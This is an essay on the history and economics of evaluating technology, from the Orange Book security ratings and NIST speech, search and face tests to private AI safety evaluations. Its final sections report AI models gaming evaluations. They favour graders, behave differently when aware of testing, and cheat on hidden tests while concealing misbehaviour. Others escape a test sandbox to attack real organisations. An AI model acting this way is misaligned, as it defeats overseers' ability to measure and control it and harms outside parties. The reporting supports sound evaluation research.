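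Stephen Walker, who had managed ARPA's security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and helped change the strategy so that companies would build secure computers as ordinary products and the government would rate them. Walker wanted to put the rating centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said he would go to the President to block the plan. They settled on a separate centre inside the NSA, which opened in 1981.

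The centre published its criteria in August 1983, and the Defense Department reissued them as a standard in 1985. People called them the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover.

| Rating | What the system had to do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or nothing | None |
| C1 | Let users control who could open their files | Manuals, test records and a short account of how the protection worked |
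| C2 | Also record what each user did, and clear old data from storage before reusing it | The same kinds of evidence, covering the added features |
| B1 | Also label data by classification and enforce the military rules | An informal model of the rules, with an explanation of how the system met them |
| B2 | Apply the rules more widely, within a more carefully structured design | A formal mathematical model and a search for covert channels |
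| B3 | Put the checks in a small, tamper-resistant core | A convincing argument that the design matched the model |
| A1 | The same as B3 | A formal analysis, using approved proof software, showing that the design matched the model |

Even A1 required proof only of the design, and a programmer could still make a mistake implementing it. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, specialists in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who had helped design an early operating system with such proofs in mind, disagreed. He argued that proving the code correct was pointless if the design was wrong, and that looking for design flaws brought the quickest benefit.

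Another reason to stop at the design was the amount of skilled labor needed to verify code. On one early project, a highly trained specialist could verify between two and six lines of code a day. A large kernel might contain 50,000 lines, which at four lines a day would take one person 12,500 working days, or about 50 years. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

### Few products reached the top

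The Orange Book was supposed to get companies to earn a C2 rating quickly, move up to B1, and then start on the more secure systems that the military really wanted. Companies soon found that evaluators read the criteria differently from the people who had written them. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, a product that controlled access to files on IBM mainframes, as a likely C2. RACF received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this check would slow the computer too much, but a competing product included it and earned a C2.

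IBM could have foreseen that problem by reading the criteria, but other requirements were vague. The final version omitted the draft's examples of real systems at each level, so evaluators had little to compare a product with. In 1988 an entry in their online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded extensive design documentation for C2 and B1 products, although the criteria required very little. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the companies' own programmers.

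From 1984 to 1998 the scheme completed 76 evaluations, including some of new versions of the same product. Only 15 were at B2 or above, and 4 of those were at A1. By 1990 just two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher, and both had grown out of government-funded research.

High ratings took years to earn and brought few sales. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a Defense Department network, began in 1984, and the system received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, and never recovered its costs. When Honeywell moved SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, and the company stopped doing the formal proofs.

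In 1981 Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading computer maker, conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers, and by 1984 it had a working prototype. The developers worked on a machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, so that nobody could secretly plant a weakness. Field trials of the full system began only in late 1989. They went well, and the team believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

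By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, a common way of connecting computers, and potential customers complained. Many were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. American export controls would probably have prevented many sales, even to close allies. Digital knew how to fix the technical problems, but Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he did not expect sales ever to repay the cost.

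### Why customers bought something else

Each of these problems made the others worse. MacKenzie and Pottinger write that the work needed for a high rating made products expensive and late, so customers bought newer, cheaper ones with less security. With fewer sales to spread the costs over, each secure system became even more expensive. Neumann observed that by the time evaluators finished with a product, its maker might be three or four versions ahead. AI evaluators face a similar problem when their benchmarks go out of date.

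A rating also covered only the configuration the evaluators had examined. In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating, but only for a computer with no network connection and its floppy disk drives disabled, a setup few offices could have used. Customers were connecting their computers together, but the Orange Book's classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers, according to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the book's contributors.

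Commercial customers had a more basic objection. Banks worried mainly about people altering data without permission, while Bell and LaPadula had concentrated on people reading it. Taken alone, their two rules would let a junior employee write to a confidential ledger he wasn't allowed to read, so a bank would need other controls to stop him. Banks also had little use for labels such as Secret and Top Secret.

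The model also caused trouble in military work. The Naval Research Laboratory tried it in a message system and found the result almost unusable. The "no write down" rule, for instance, prevents an officer with a secret message open from sending an unclassified reply. In 1985 John McLean, a researcher at the laboratory, described an imaginary computer that answers any request by reducing everything in it to the lowest classification. He claimed that it satisfied Bell and LaPadula's theorem, although anyone could then read all its files. Whether his example refutes the model is disputed, but it was a warning that a correct proof may still leave out part of what people mean by security.

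Government customers might have sustained the market, but they often asked for strong security when they invited bids and then waived or weakened the requirement. Companies responded when the government insisted. Under a 1987 policy, agencies that handled national security information had to use C2 systems, and officials promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Sixteen evaluations were completed from 1984 to 1989, and 60 from 1990 to 1998. But C2 was a modest rating for ordinary commercial products, and it didn't require the military rules. The shift to C2 also coincided with the end of new projects aimed at B2 and above.

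### The Common Criteria

The American scheme accepted only American companies, so other countries set up their own, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. European officials also objected that the Orange Book tied the number of security features to the strength of the evidence. A device with few features but a rigorous proof did not fit its ratings well. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that largely separates features from evidence, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart around 1999. By the time Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

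A certificate should be useful if certified products have fewer serious flaws than others. Independent researchers began to publish weaknesses in commercial products in the late 1990s, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He cites a 2008 conference talk and gives no counts. A fair comparison would also have to account for popularity, because attackers and researchers spend more time on widely used products.

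The conclusions of the officials who ran the scheme carry more weight, because these officials had a strong incentive to defend their own work. From about 2005, some of them questioned whether the evaluations worked. They eventually decided that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit, and moved to narrower tests of specified features. In 2014 the American branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. These conclusions are about large commercial systems, however, and don't settle whether mathematical proof can make a small kernel more secure.

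The programme's defenders can point to later work on that question. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws on the cancelled VAX project for advice on designing and verifying secure systems. Heiser and Elphinstone describe seL4, the first operating-system kernel for which researchers completely verified the code and not just the design. The Orange Book had left that step for a future rating beyond A1. Some current systems, including a version of Linux, can enforce mandatory rules of the kind the military wanted, though mostly for specialised uses.

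### What the military's money bought

Basic access controls would probably have become common without this research. RACF and two competing products were already on sale before the Orange Book appeared, though Lipner considers it an open question whether other companies would have added C2 features anyway. The formal models and proofs are less likely to have been developed without government funding. A group at Case Western Reserve University developed a model similar to Bell and LaPadula's at about the same time, but the same Air Force division paid for both. Commercial customers did not want high-rated systems even after the government had paid for the underlying theory, so companies probably had little reason to fund that theory themselves.

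Public money therefore produced a rigorous way to evaluate computers that the market probably would not have produced, at least not so soon. But the method was not relevant to most customers, and its rigour did not persuade them to use it. The evaluators were independent of the companies they judged, but the criteria were still unclear and the evaluations slow. The government also had conflicting interests. It wanted secure computers for itself but restricted their export, partly because foreign adversaries who used them would be harder to spy on.

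Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making companies take security more seriously but blames it for drawing researchers into "blind alleys", including the formal models of military secrecy. The government had funded research on the problem that mattered most to its armed forces, and that problem dominated American computer security research for more than a decade.

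## Government tests of speech and face recognition

In the 1980s, while the Orange Book's evaluators were reading companies' design documents, another part of the Pentagon began testing speech recognition software by counting its errors. These tests are the closest precedent for today's AI evaluations, because public agencies paid to measure AI systems that companies and universities had built.

### An attack on speech research

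John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 he chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. Liberman (2010) quotes the letter in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a leading IBM researcher. Pierce compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything definite. He thought a general dictation machine was impossible unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker. Liberman takes him to mean that engineers should wait until scientists had laid the foundations.

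Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for several years, according to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese article that borrows the title of Pierce's letter. Most other American researchers left the field or turned to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from one speaker. But in 1971 ARPA, a federal agency, set up a study group whose goals included a thousand-word vocabulary (EBSCO), and the resulting programme ran until 1976. American funding was then low for about ten years.

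IBM continued its speech research, and from 1972 Fred Jelinek's group there compared methods on the same recordings, using a score that a computer could calculate. This answered Pierce's complaint, because each comparison was a proper experiment. Jelinek also wanted to share expensive resources, such as dictionaries, with researchers outside IBM, partly to reduce his own group's costs.

In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA (ARPA's later name), turned IBM's way of working into a competition between research groups. Every group received the same task and training recordings. NIST, which had no speech software of its own to promote, then scored their systems on recordings the groups had not seen. Groups without DARPA money could enter if they followed the same rules, and many did, hoping to win funding later.

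Some researchers complained that being tested twice a year made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but they eventually came to test their own systems every hour. The tests also let newcomers join the field without inventing a task or collecting their own data, and DARPA could show its superiors steady progress before anyone had a successful product.

### Word error rate

The main score was the word error rate. A computer lines up the software's transcript with what the speaker said and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). Then

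word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a doctor dictates "the patient should not take more than fifteen milligrams today", and the software writes "the patient should take more than fifty milligrams a day". It has dropped "not", written "fifty" for "fifteen" and "day" for "today", and added "a". The doctor spoke ten words, so the rate is

(2 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 40 percent

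This score is easy to calculate, and two laboratories with the same transcripts will get the same answer. But it treats every word as equally important. The rate would have been 10 percent whether the software's only mistake was to drop "not" or to write "a patient" for "the patient", though the second mistake would harm nobody. The score suited DARPA, which mainly wanted to know whether the technology was improving, but a hospital checking whether dictation was safe would have needed a different one.

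### Putting a price on a shared test

DARPA later extended the approach to searching through documents. Cyril Cleverdon had worked out how to test this at Britain's Cranfield College of Aeronautics in the 1950s. The tester needs a collection of documents, a list of requests, and people's judgements about which documents are relevant to each request. Two scores matter:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

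precision = relevant documents found / all documents returned

If 20 documents are relevant and a system returns 40, including 15 of the relevant ones, its recall is 75 percent and its precision is 37.5 percent. A system can usually raise its recall by returning more documents, but this tends to lower its precision.

More than thirty years later, the largest collection in common use still had only about 12,000 documents. Companies already selling searches of large databases doubted that methods tested on such small collections would work on theirs. According to a NIST speech, DARPA asked NIST in 1990 to build a collection of about a million documents. Donna Harman, the NIST researcher who built it, persuaded DARPA to let outsiders use it too. The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), in 1992, used about 750,000 documents.

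NIST later commissioned a study of whether TREC had been worth the money. For Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, the comparison was a world in which no public agency had supported TREC. They asked researchers to state in dollars how much they had benefited from its collections, methods and workshops. Of the 93 respondents in the United States, 28 worked for companies, which together accounted for 58 percent of what American companies spent on this kind of research. Rowe and colleagues discounted all the costs and benefits to 1991 at 7 percent a year and divided one by the other:

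without extrapolating beyond the survey: $53.3 million / $15.9 million = 3.35

extrapolating to the rest of the country: $80.7 million / $15.9 million = 5.07

Each dollar spent on TREC brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. This estimate comes from a survey, which is a reasonable way to value something that has no price, but respondents lost nothing by naming a high figure. All but one of those who answered the question had used TREC's collections, and researchers who had no use for TREC were probably less likely to reply.

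The ratio leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines, which could be much larger. Respondents guessed that TREC was responsible for 32 percent of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with an interview in the same study. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search, but said it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because it did not keep up with the size of the search companies' own collections.

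The study is more convincing about why nobody had built a large collection earlier. Few organisations would pay for one when their competitors would get much of the benefit, which is Arrow's argument again. Rowe and colleagues found that no other organisation, in any country, was actively working on the problem when NIST took it up. Progress had been slow for some twenty years by then, even though a search industry already existed and could have paid for one.

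### Searching for a face among millions

NIST also tests face recognition software, free of charge. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which conceals how the software works, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developer has never seen. The tests now run continuously, but each developer can submit a program to the main tests only once every four months. This limit makes it harder to keep adjusting a program until one version happens to do well on the hidden photographs.

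Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, reported on 127 programs from about forty developers. The main dataset held 26.6 million photographs, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people. To measure progress, NIST repeated a test from its 2014 report, in which each program searched for a person among 1.6 million others.

| Share of searches that failed | Best program in the 2014 report | Best program in the 2018 report |
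|---|---|---|
| The right person was not first on the list | 4.1 percent | 0.23 percent |
| The program missed the right person when false alarms were limited to 1 in 1,000 searches | 9.7 percent | 1.6 percent |

NIST (2018) announced that face recognition software had become 20 times better. That figure is roughly right for a detective who has one photograph and time to look through a list of candidates. But a licensing office that checks thousands of applicants a day for false identities can't study a list for each one, so it needs the program to return nothing when the applicant isn't in the database. Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the staff ten people to investigate for every 10,000 honest applicants. At that rate, the best program had improved about sixfold. When the database grew to 12 million people, even leading programs missed 10 to 16 percent of the people they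 should have found.

Programs have improved a great deal since then. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15 percent for a leading program from the Japanese company NEC. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells identity systems, announced it had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with 12 million people. It also said its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The company is advertising its own results, but NIST publishes the scores, so competitors can check them.

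NIST runs a separate test of how well programs can tell whether two photographs show the same person, as passport gates do. More than 350 programs have entered it, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Iris ID's program, a new entrant that finished near the middle of the field, missed about 1.1 percent of true matches in its best category when set to accept one false match in a million.

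Keeping the photographs hidden also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. NIST (2021) removed pictures that did not belong in its search test, including tattoos of faces, faces printed on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. Every program's error rate fell. Developers could not have found these pictures themselves, so they had to rely on NIST to check its own work.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

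In December 2019, NIST published a comparison of how well 189 programs from 99 developers worked for different groups of people, which the 2018 report had not covered. When the programs compared pairs of photographs, many of them wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. With a hundredfold gap, a program that wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different white people would wrongly match 3 in every 1,000 such pairs in another group. Programs developed in Asia showed no such large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the photographs used for training affect these error rates.

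A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. NIST (2019) applied one fixed threshold to every group. In some of the search tests, NIST chose the threshold that gave a set false alarm rate for white men and used it for everyone else. This is realistic because an airport normally uses one setting for all its passengers. The average false match rate over all passengers could be low even if one group had most of the false matches.

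NIST could make these comparisons because government agencies already had millions of photographs, along with each person's age, sex, and race or country of birth. A university or a company would have found it very hard to collect anything similar. Much of the government's contribution was access to these data, just as at Langley it was access to the Army's aircraft.

### Accurate software and safe use

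Even the 2019 study measured the accuracy of software, and accurate software can still contribute to serious harm. When police search for a suspect, they may set the program to return the 50 most similar faces, whether or not the culprit is in the database. An officer then decides whether any of them is the right person. Grother and colleagues note that people make mistakes here, but their test covered neither human reviewers nor live systems such as border gates. Police could therefore arrest an innocent person even if the program worked exactly as it did in the test.

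A shared score can also narrow research. New methods often do worse than established ones at first, so groups that must compete every few months have a reason to keep refining what they already have. In a talk on the history of speech research, held by the Saras Institute, Joseph Mariani describes criticism of the evaluation approach in 1995 and 1996. He also observes that speech software improved much more than scientists' knowledge of how people recognise speech.

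The agency that pays for research also chooses the task. For years, much machine translation research focused on translating into English, because the US government wanted to know what people abroad were saying. Microsoft, which wanted to sell its products abroad, needed translation out of English.

DARPA's success poses a problem for both Pierce's view and the claim that evaluation needs basic research. Pierce wanted scientists to understand speech before engineers tried to build machines that recognised it. Liberman, writing in 2010, thought engineers had made speech recognition useful through decades of small improvements, without a major breakthrough. Public money was important to this progress, but it paid mostly for data, scoring and competing engineering projects. Researchers could measure the word error rate without a theory of how people understand speech. The same approach may work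 less well for AI safety, because researchers don't yet agree on what to count.

### Tests from universities and companies

The large fall in face recognition errors after 2013 came from a new method, the convolutional neural network, which most of the industry adopted within five years. Much of the early research on these networks used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public benchmark that the University of Massachusetts had built from news photographs. NIST measured the advance and may have encouraged companies to adopt the method faster, but the university's benchmark played a larger part in the underlying research.

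Grother and colleagues considered that benchmark too easy. It tested whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same person, and it allowed a high rate of false matches. The University of Washington's MegaFace involved searches of a much larger collection, but its main score was how often the right person came first. Licensing offices and border agencies need to find people in a huge database with very few false alarms, and neither benchmark concentrated on this. NIST tested for it because government agencies were among the main users, and the Department of Homeland Security partly funded the 2018 tests.

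Companies built good tests when they needed them for their own products. IBM was using fixed test sets well before DARPA did, and the web search companies' collections eventually outgrew TREC's. By 2017 industry was paying the full cost of an annual speech and language workshop that the government had helped fund. Without DARPA, companies and universities would probably still have developed shared tests of speech and face recognition, though perhaps years later for speech, because so many of them had left that field. They would have had more trouble replacing NIST's face tests, which relied on government photographs and on an agency that sold no software.

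### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST began to offer similar tests for current AI models. NIST (2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) as a neutral place to compare models on data that their developers have not seen. An outside organisation supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can obtain. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed computing environment and publishes the scores with estimates of their uncertainty. Because the developers never receive the data, they can't train their models on it. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST protects both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. Agencies and companies can therefore contribute data they would not be willing to publish.

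The first three tests are for models that can interpret images as well as text. One uses data on quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures, another uses genomic data, and the third uses questions about events in videos, for public safety work. AITE opened with results from a single model. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it has set no dates for its later phases.

Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) says that AITE focuses on "AI model safety analysis", but NIST's documents describe tests of how well models perform tasks. A separate centre at NIST evaluates the risks of frontier models. A model could interpret every quantum dot image correctly and still help someone break into a computer network. NIST also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. In August 2026 it published a draft framework to help organisations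 design evaluations for their own purposes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

AITE's hidden data should prevent developers from training on the answers, as hidden data has in the face tests. But a frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if it has never seen the questions before. This problem does not arise with a face recognition program, which processes a photograph the same way at NIST as at an airport.

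## AI safety evaluation by companies and private evaluators

AI companies, non-profit groups and donors had been devising tests of dangerous capabilities for more than three years when NIST opened AITE in July 2026. They invented most of today's methods, paid for them and ran the tests, which is the strongest argument against the claim that evaluation needs government-funded research.

### Tests in company system cards

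A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. Dangerous-capability tests assess whether the model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon or breaking into computers, or whether it could carry out AI research without people. OpenAI published an early system card, for GPT-4, in March 2023. A team at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. That team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a separate non-profit.

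The leading companies then wrote policies that tie such tests to decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds in several areas and requires stronger safeguards for a model that crosses one. Companies wrote many of the tests themselves and took others from outside organizations. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, led work on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse built LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research.

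Arrow's argument implies that markets will fund too little of this work, but donors don't need to earn a return on it. METR has relied mainly on donations, including about $17 million that the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, raised for it in 2024. The companies also had reason to fund the work, since a model that helped someone commit a massacre would be a disaster for its maker.

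### How METR computes a time horizon

Most people can't tell what a model can do from a score of 70 percent on a benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring models in units of human working time. Its measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

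METR first timed experts on tasks in programming and related fields. It then ran each model on the same tasks several times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half.

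A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 0.6 (both invented) would succeed on 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to this gap, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model. The paper also notes that METR chose only tasks that a computer could score automatically, the kind on which AI training works best.

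Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours in just under four years.

METR's idea was new, but it used some existing mathematics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method as a form of item-response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of candidates from the same set of answers. The statistician Allan Birnbaum brought the logistic curve into that theory in the 1950s, in reports for the US Air Force. METR was therefore using basic research that taxpayers had partly funded for reasons unrelated to AI.

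METR published its data, which allowed others to check its work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed results on 228 tasks and found that, overall, the time humans took on a task was a good guide to how hard it was for AI, but that the relationship had a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

A longer time horizon doesn't establish that a model is useful in a real job. METR tested usefulness in a randomised experiment in 2025. Experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time. Those tools are now old, but the experiment shows that a private evaluator will sometimes pay to check whether test scores predict real-world performance.

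### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Biology benchmarks have a similar weakness. A model may answer expert questions well and still be of little use to a beginner, who doesn't know what to ask and has never handled living cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the largest public trial of its kind. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts.

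The study had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which supplies they needed.

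The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. An independent statistician made the random draw with the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public stream of random numbers, so that others could check that nobody had tampered with the draw.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks:

4 / 77 = 5.2 percent with AI

5 / 76 = 6.6 percent with the internet alone

This difference is well within what chance would produce, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect because few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or it could have more than doubled it.

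Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On the cell-culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than anything else.

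Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overstate how much models help beginners in a laboratory. Their result is not an estimate of the worst case, because the models are more than a year old and the participants had only four hours of training with them. Some participants never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

The trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, and two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. It received no government grant. Staff from six AI companies helped design and run it. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

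Industry funding risks the sponsorship bias that Lundh and colleagues found in drug trials. The funders of Hong and colleagues' trial could not dictate its design, but two of them, including the Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their main measure before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group. Most AI evaluations have much weaker protection against bias.

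### What only the companies have

An AI company can test a model, including unfinished versions, for months before releasing it to the public. It has the computing power to repeat a test thousands of times. If the model misbehaves, staff can search the training records to find out when the behavior began and what the model was being rewarded for.

Companies choose what outside evaluators can see. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that this access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Companies usually hide this reasoning from customers.

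Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses some of the worst dangers. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and outsiders can't learn this by questioning the model. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is another reason to evaluate from inside the company.

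Private researchers with access have begun to study these problems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises its earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. That work also found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. This is use-inspired basic research, and it depended on OpenAI's permission.

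### Flaws in two coding benchmarks

Private evaluation has also had some serious failures. These directly support the case for funding basic research only when they come from missing basic knowledge. Failures caused by poor engineering or weak incentives may call for other remedies.

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix a real software bug from a written description. Automated tests that the model can't see then check the fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and keep the 500 best, which became SWE-bench Verified. Companies widely quoted their scores on it, and OpenAI also tracked such coding abilities under its Preparedness Framework.

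OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to faults that the description left out.

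Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. Some models were also succeeding for the wrong reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its chain of thought drew on the software's later release notes. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, which must have been in their training data.

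OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks built by the data company Scale AI, but withdrew this advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and that five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 of them broken, while a parallel review that relied more on AI agents found 200. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken.

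The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. This was possible because some tests accepted incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the software's version history.

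These were mostly engineering failures. No new theory is needed to see that a test shouldn't require a name the task never mentioned, and government testers had kept their test data hidden since the speech recognition contests of the 1980s. The benchmarks' makers collected tasks from existing software projects, which is much cheaper than having programmers write new ones.

Incentives made the problem worse because the maker of a free benchmark gains little by paying several engineers to check every item, as Esposito and Zhang's argument would predict. OpenAI eventually paid for this checking because it needed the scores for its own decisions, and it published the results even though they undercut its earlier advice. More money for checking would have helped, but a company or a foundation could have provided it as easily as a government.

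### Scoring a model that cheats

METR had more difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Sol sometimes extracted information about the hidden tests or found source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

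| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating had removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, so almost no data constrained the curve at that end. METR's range for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was much narrower, at 75 to 350 minutes.

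METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

METR could solve part of this problem with engineering, by closing the loopholes and writing more long tasks, though that is expensive when each task takes a skilled person a week or more to complete. But better software wouldn't settle how much credit to give a model that cheats by finding the answer. Cheating this way takes considerable skill, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the work without cheating. METR's standard rule is to treat the model as if it couldn't. Nobody has a well-tested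 answer to this question of validity.

METR raised a harder problem in the same report. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because the company would then probably notice worse behaviour too. But if a later model cheats less, it may have become more honest, or training may have made it better at avoiding detection. METR writes that a traditional pre-release test can't show which has happened. This is the clearest case in private evaluation of missing basic knowledge, and it supports the claim better than faulty coding tests do. But progress on it requires access to model training as well as money.

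### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured.

Isolating a computer is ordinary engineering, and the military's "tiger teams" were testing computer defences by the early 1970s. Anthropic's mistake was a configuration error that more careful staff could have prevented without learning anything new about AI.

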